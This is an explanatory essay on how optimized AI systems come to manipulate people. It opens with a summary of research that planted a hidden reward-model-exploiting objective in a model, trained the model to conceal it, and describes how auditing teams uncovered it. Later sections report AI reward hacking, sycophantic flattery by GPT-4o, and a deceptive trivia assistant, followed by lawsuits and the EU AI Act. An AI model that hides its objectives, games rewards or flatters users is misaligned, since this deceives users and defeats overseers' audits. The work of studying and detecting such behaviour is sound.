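A model's behavior is easier to detect than the reason for it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) tested whether auditors could discover a hidden objective that the researchers had planted in a model.

In "Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives", researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate or marking down advice to see a doctor. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on fake papers, memos and blog posts describing these errors, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, and even new ones described in a news article in its prompt. It had apparently learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly. Further training taught it to keep this aim secret.

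Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model.

| Team | Access | What led to the hidden aim | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | An internal pattern that pointed to the fake documents | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Forced openings and internal patterns | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | Forced openings, then a text search of the data | 10 |
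| 4 | Conversation only | Nothing; the team failed | Over 70 |

The internal patterns came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activity into many separate patterns. Researchers interpret each pattern by looking at the training passages that trigger it most. Team 1's only active member fed the model a sentence about an AI with worrying behavior, looked at which patterns responded, and found the fake documents in 90 minutes.

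A forced opening means writing the first words of the model's answer and letting it continue. Team 3 began answers with what looked like a private note about things not to mention. Some of the continuations mentioned reward models and a study from Oxford, which gave the team search terms. The team had come across a fake document moments earlier by searching for a made-up person's name that kept recurring.

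All three successful teams found the answer in the training data, and Team 3 did so without looking inside the model, so inspecting internals, as Teams 1 and 2 did, wasn't necessary. Marks and colleagues later ran Team 1's sentence through an ordinary semantic search, using a small separate model, and a fake document ranked 20th. Sparse autoencoders did have an advantage when the auditor started from an example of the behavior, such as a recipe with needless chocolate, because the text search usually failed in those cases.

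Team 4 noticed a lot of odd behavior. When its members asked the model to rate its own sycophancy, it answered 8.5 out of 10 on average. But they identified less than 15% of the planted behaviors and couldn't rule out that someone had directly trained each quirk into the model. Outside auditors of commercial chatbots are in much the same position.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (December 2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B and released the model and its data. Questioning this version did not reveal its secret. Marks and colleagues had extracted the secret in 11.4% of attempts by having their model complete a text about the assistant, but this almost never worked on the replication.

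A sparse autoencoder made for the ordinary Llama model found one pattern that became active when the new model quoted needless population figures, added pointless decimals or recommended films, all of which were planted behaviors. The pattern also responded to the fake documents. But in the original Llama it responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so its meaning isn't obvious. The researchers didn't run a game with human teams, so it's unclear whether an auditor would have recognized the pattern as a clue.

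### Why a planted flaw may be easier to find

The fake documents stated the aim the auditors were looking for. No such document describes a habit that a model learns from thousands of small preferences. In one respect, though, the model with the planted aim was harder to audit, because its makers trained it to hide that aim, which ordinary sycophancy doesn't require.

Probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, can fail to detect misleading programs. One probe detected bad programs with an AUROC of 99.3% when researchers had trained the model to misbehave on a hidden cue. Wen and colleagues improved the method and tried it on their own model, whose misleading programs had emerged from RL, but it did little better than guessing. A hidden cue may create a distinct pattern of internal activity that a probe can find, whereas writing a program that merely passes easy tests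 may involve the same internal activity as an honest mistake.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) supports the general worry. It examined 33 models with planted traits and found that training on one narrow subject leaves unusually strong traces in a model's activations, even when it processes unrelated text. Ordinary training mixes many aims and would probably leave much fainter traces.

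Detection also depends on how researchers plant the flaw. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviors in 56 models and had an AI agent investigate each model. With conversation alone, the agent identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which had a second model write many openings for the audited model to complete, raised this to 58.0%. With that tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned the behavior from documents describing it. The tool helped much less with models trained on example conversations, a method closer to how chatbots acquire their habits.

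The agent reliably found flattery just by chatting, because the flattery showed in ordinary replies. Deferring to users was harder to spot. The agent identified it in 17 of 64 runs through conversation alone, and in 41 of 64 when it could read summaries of longer test conversations.

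## How much is emergent and how much designed

No study seems to have estimated how often optimization produces tactics that nobody planned. This is hard to measure because an auditor who has only the finished system can rarely tell how it acquired a tactic. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues observed that people generally craft dark patterns by hand, but they expected training incentives to account for a significant portion of the manipulative behavior that AI systems learn. These are judgments rather than counts, and they could both be true, since the first is about interface features and the second is about learned behavior.

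### Why the known cases don't give a rate

Companies hold most of the evidence. Carroll and colleagues point out that the owner of a possibly manipulative system has no obvious reason to let outsiders examine it, and that research on a live system usually breaches the user agreement. Companies employ capable researchers, but executives may withhold funding from work that threatens profits.

Public databases of AI incidents miss many cases too. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters between a harm and its appearance in a database. The harm has to be detectable, and someone has to recognize it as an AI failure. A record has to survive and reach someone who reports it. Finally, the database has to pick up the report and classify it as within scope.

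Emergent tactics are likely to fail at the early filters, because a person who has watched videos for two hours too long may not notice any harm, let alone blame a ranking model. These losses multiply, so if an emergent tactic were half as likely as a designed one to pass each of the first four filters, it would be one-sixteenth as likely to pass all four. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that public interest in AI increases reporting, while incidents that have become routine attract less coverage. Its best guess is that underreporting heavily dominates.

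Academic research probably overrepresents emergent exploitation, because a chatbot that learns to flatter is a more interesting finding than another shop with a fake countdown timer, and a team whose chatbot stays harmless has less to publish. Some negative results are published, such as the YouTube study in which recommendations were less partisan than viewers' own choices, but nobody knows how many others are not.

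### Fifteen cases

The table sorts the main cases by origin. It leaves out systems, such as Chai's chatbot, where tuning worked but nobody identified a tactic.

| Case and result | Who or what produced the tactic | What selected it | Real people affected? | Named bias shown? | Did developers know? | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Iliad: cancelling Prime took at least six clicks | Staff | Cancellations prevented | Customers | Partly (default effect) | Yes, the FTC alleges | Designed |
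| Infinite scroll and autoplay: allegedly keep people watching | Product teams | Not established | Users | No | Disputed | Designed |
| Prime sign-up page: some people joined by mistake | Staff | Sign-ups | Customers | Partly (default effect) | Yes, the FTC alleges | Selected |
| Upworthy: negative words drew more clicks | Editors | Clicks | Readers | Yes (negativity bias) | No sign of it | Selected |
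| Dezfouli and colleagues: people chose the target square 70% of the time | RL system | Simulated people's choices | Volunteers | No | Yes, steering was the goal | Emergent |
| Li and Yin: altered explanations made some decisions less fair | Search algorithm | Predicted decisions | Volunteers | No | Yes, steering was the goal | Emergent |
| Meta's ads: people who clicked on scams were likely to see more | Delivery system | Predicted clicks | Users | No | Yes, by internal documents | Emergent |
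| Facebook's 2018 feed: divisive posts did well | Ranking model | Predicted responses | Users | No | Yes, by 2019 | Emergent |
| Twitter's 2023 feed: political posts were angrier | Ranking model | Predicted responses | Users | No | Unknown | Emergent |
| GPT-4o in 2025: flattered users | Chat model | Rewards that included user ratings | Users | Probably (confirmation bias) | Not before launch | Emergent |
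| Wen and colleagues: evaluators accepted more wrong answers | Language model | Reward model or easy tests | Paid evaluators | No | Researchers were testing for it | Emergent |
| Williams and colleagues: chatbot encouraged relapse | Language model | Simulated ratings | No | No | Researchers expected it | Emergent |
| El and Zou: slightly more deceptive sales pitches | Language model | Simulated choices | Only in a 38-person test | No | Researchers were testing for it | Emergent |
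| Llama 4 Maverick: experimental version ranked far higher | Engineers or training | Human preferences | Voters | No | Partly | Unclear |
| Companion apps: resisted 37% of goodbyes | Unknown | Unknown | Users | Yes, for one tactic (curiosity) | Unknown | Unclear |

Nine of the 15 cases are emergent, or 11 counting selected cases. Excluding the two cases that relied on simulated people leaves 13, of which seven are emergent, or nine counting selected cases. Also excluding the three experiments on volunteers and paid evaluators leaves ten commercial cases, of which four are emergent, two selected, two designed and two unclear. None of the four emergent commercial cases clearly demonstrates a named bias, although GPT-4o comes close.

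These fractions depend heavily on what counts as one case. If each of the 140 shopping sites with deceptive countdown timers were a separate designed case, the emergent share would fall from nine in 15 to nine in 155, or about 6%. Counting the people affected would instead raise the emergent share, since Facebook's feed is one row in the table but reaches billions of users. The table can therefore show that emergent tactics exist in products, but not how common they are.

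### Codings that could go the other way

The two feeds are the most debatable cases. The ranking model learned to put hostile posts first from what people respond to, and nobody wrote that tactic as a variant. The process still resembles selection, because users wrote the posts and a metric picked among them. Engineers chose the weights, though apparently not to promote hostility. Carroll and colleagues note that platforms have had to demote angry posts and clickbait by hand, which would be odd if they had wanted them at the top. They also warn that social networks and the supply of posts may explain part of the pattern.

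For scam ads, the table codes the delivery system's choice of audience, not the ads themselves, which scammers designed.

Amazon's sign-up page counts as selected because Amazon brought it back after a clearer page had reduced subscriptions. It would count as designed if an early memo showed that someone had proposed the orange button to catch inattentive shoppers. Infinite scroll and autoplay are designed in the sense that people specified them, but the companies and their accusers disagree about whether those people meant to exploit a human weakness.

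Dezfouli and colleagues, and Li and Yin, both designed their systems to steer people, so GPT-4o is better evidence of what an ordinary commercial goal can produce. OpenAI wanted GPT-4o to give answers that users liked, but had not asked it to flatter them.

### When an accident becomes a choice

A company can discover a tactic it did not design and then choose whether to keep it. Facebook's feed may have favored divisive posts at first without anyone planning it. After the company's data scientists had measured the problem and Zuckerberg had ruled out fixes that reduced interaction too much, whatever remained of the effect was partly a decision. OpenAI, by contrast, began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o within days of its release.

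People can also select an emergent tactic without understanding it. Carroll and colleagues describe an outer loop around training, in which engineers retrain a model, adjust its settings and keep the version that does best. Suppose one of five versions has learned to send notifications when users are lonely. The team sees only that this version has the best retention, and launches it.

Designed tactics can become emergent ones too, as when a language model adds a dark pattern to a shop page unasked.

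### What juries and regulators have learned about company knowledge

Lawsuits over addictive design have made some of this knowledge public. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) reports that she started using YouTube at age 6 and Instagram at 11. Her lawyers showed jurors internal documents in which Zuckerberg and other Meta executives described efforts to attract children and teenagers and keep them on the platform. In closing, her lead lawyer argued that documents from both companies indicated they understood the platforms could be addictive, according to TheWrap's *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million*.

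The jury in the case against Meta and YouTube awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and another $3 million in punitive damages. Daily Journal's *Punitive damages awarded after Meta, YouTube negligence verdict* reports that jurors split 10–2 on negligence and found that both companies had acted with malice. Under California law, malice can mean conscious disregard for other people's safety, so the finding doesn't establish that anyone set out to exploit a bias.

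Meta argued that Kaley's difficulties came from a hard upbringing. YouTube argued that it resembles television more than social media. Both said she had turned to their platforms to cope with problems she already had. The judge denied them a new trial in June, and both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

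The law also affects what such trials can reveal about whether a tactic was designed or emergent. Section 230, a US law, shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so Kaley's lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay. That strategy brings out documents about what people designed, but gives lawyers less reason to investigate what the ranking models had learned. Evidence that a company wanted to keep teenagers on an app also doesn't show that it knew a particular tactic works through a particular weakness.

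A second trial might have produced more evidence. Twenty-nine US states sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of deliberately designing features that addict children and hiding the danger. The trial opened in August 2026 and ended within about a week, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Virginia's attorney general said that Meta had intentionally deceived the public. Meta said the agreement built on its long-standing efforts to support teenagers and their parents. It will limit likes and time on the platform for teenagers (Lecher, 2026, *Meta to pay $17 billion*). Meta settled before Zuckerberg could testify, and no jury decided what the company had known.

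Although a New Mexico jury's $375 million verdict against Meta is sometimes grouped with these cases, jurors there found that Meta had misled users about safety, according to Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. State investigators had built that case by posing as children and recording the sexual solicitations they received, WCCB Charlotte's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* reports.

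The European Commission has made two preliminary findings against TikTok, one about a designed feature and one about learned behavior. The first, in February 2026, concerned infinite scroll, which the Commission believes can push people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The second, in November, concerned the ranking of the "For You" feed. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with videos about topics such as sadness or body image, the more of them the algorithm recommends.

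*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that TikTok's own risk assessments had identified some of these problems. The Commission alleges that the company neither analyzed the risks properly nor set adequate safeguards. If that is right, the effect may well have been emergent, and TikTok knew about at least part of it. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and can still respond before a final decision.

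### Can a system manipulate people if nobody means it to?

Whether emergent tactics count as manipulation is disputed. Most philosophers of manipulation hold that the manipulator must intend to get someone to do something, while showing too little concern for that person as an agent. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* describes a stricter version by Robert Noggle, in which manipulators intend their victims to make a mistake. If the intention must be human, a feed that came to work against its users by accident does not manipulate them, however careless its engineers were.

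Carroll and colleagues ask whether the system itself could have something like intent. They count a system as intending a behavior if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behavior affects some objective. Intent in this sense does not imply consciousness, and they insist that designers remain responsible. They also cite a more precise test by co-author Henry Ashton, under which a system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it.

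A ranking model that predicts comments arguably passes this test for the comment, but it doesn't pass for the reader's anger, which it neither observes nor needs to predict. The case for intent is stronger with the lying trivia assistant built by Musaffar and colleagues, because it predicted how its answers would affect the team's trust up to five rounds ahead.

If manipulation is defined without requiring intent, a system that misleads someone once while trying actions at random would count as a manipulator, which Carroll and colleagues consider too lax. But if intent is required, an investigator needs to know what the system predicts and values, and researchers have no agreed way to read that from a large model. The paper does not settle on a definition, but it cites a middle position from the philosopher Marcia Baron, who requires only an aim and recklessness about how one achieves it.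 That would cover a company that has measured a harmful effect and let it continue.

Other accounts of manipulation replace intent with a different criterion. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) describes a hypothetical Instagram engineer who expects an algorithm to find videos that users already want. Instead, it learns to show extremist videos because people can't look away. It is difficult to define manipulation in a way that includes this case but excludes influence that isn't manipulative. If Daniel, three months sober, sees a stranger who looks like his former partner and suddenly wants to get drunk, the stranger has bypassed his reasoning but hasn't manipulated him.

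The proposed solution requires that the influence bypass people's reasoning and be there partly because it does so. The algorithm shows extremist videos because they hold people's attention by bypassing their reasoning, whereas the stranger's face has nothing to do with Daniel. Cardiff University's *Rethinking Manipulation* similarly focuses on an influence's function, without requiring a human purpose.

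This account suits optimized systems well because researchers can test it by comparing a system before and after tuning. The phrase "bypass people's reasoning" is still a problem, because some Twitter users who saw attacks on their opponents said they wanted to see them.

The count depends on how manipulation is defined. If it requires a developer who intended to exploit a weakness, at most the two designed cases in the table clearly qualify by origin. If a tactic only has to be there because it gets around people's judgment, as many as 13 cases might qualify. In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, Christian Tarsney argues for a third approach, holding AI-generated content to stricter standards than people ordinarily face.

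### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act tries to cover both intended and unintended manipulation. Article 5(1)(a), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces, applies only if all of these hold:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
3. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behavior. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to one they would not otherwise have made.
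4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the original proposal covered only systems intended to modify behavior, and lawmakers later added the words about effect to cover systems that distort behavior without anyone intending it. But the word "purposefully" stayed in the second condition, and it is not obvious whose purpose it refers to. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposes interpreting it in terms of a system that plans, which would distinguish systematic manipulation from a chance result. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests inferring a purpose from the designers, the product, the user or the foreseeable effect. It concedes that an AI system has no guilty mind and so would generally fail criminal law's test of intent.

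The Commission's guidelines take the broader view that the ban can apply without any intent to harm. They are not binding, but authorities and courts are likely to find them persuasive, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. The ban took effect in February 2025 and the penalties that August.

For most cases in the table, harm would be harder to show than intent. A gloomy headline or an extra minute with a companion app falls far short of the important damage to health or finances that Recital 29 describes. A chatbot that persuades a recovering addict to relapse would easily meet that condition.

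Other areas of law differ on whether intent is required. Carroll and colleagues report that market manipulation must be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom. Most American laws on deceptive trade practices do not require intent, but courts treat proof of it as key evidence. That favors companies whose tactics emerged unnoticed, since there may be no written evidence of intent.

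The Commission's two findings against TikTok rest on a different law, the Digital Services Act, which makes large platforms assess and reduce the risks they create. Under that law, a regulator can act against a learned effect without proving that someone planned it. Martin reports that officials described the November case as EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based ranking and, as far as they knew, the first worldwide. According to Chan, they want TikTok to stop relying on viewing time to choose videos and to give more weight to users' stated preferences. This would change the proxy itself, without requiring anyone to identify every tactic the old one rewarded.
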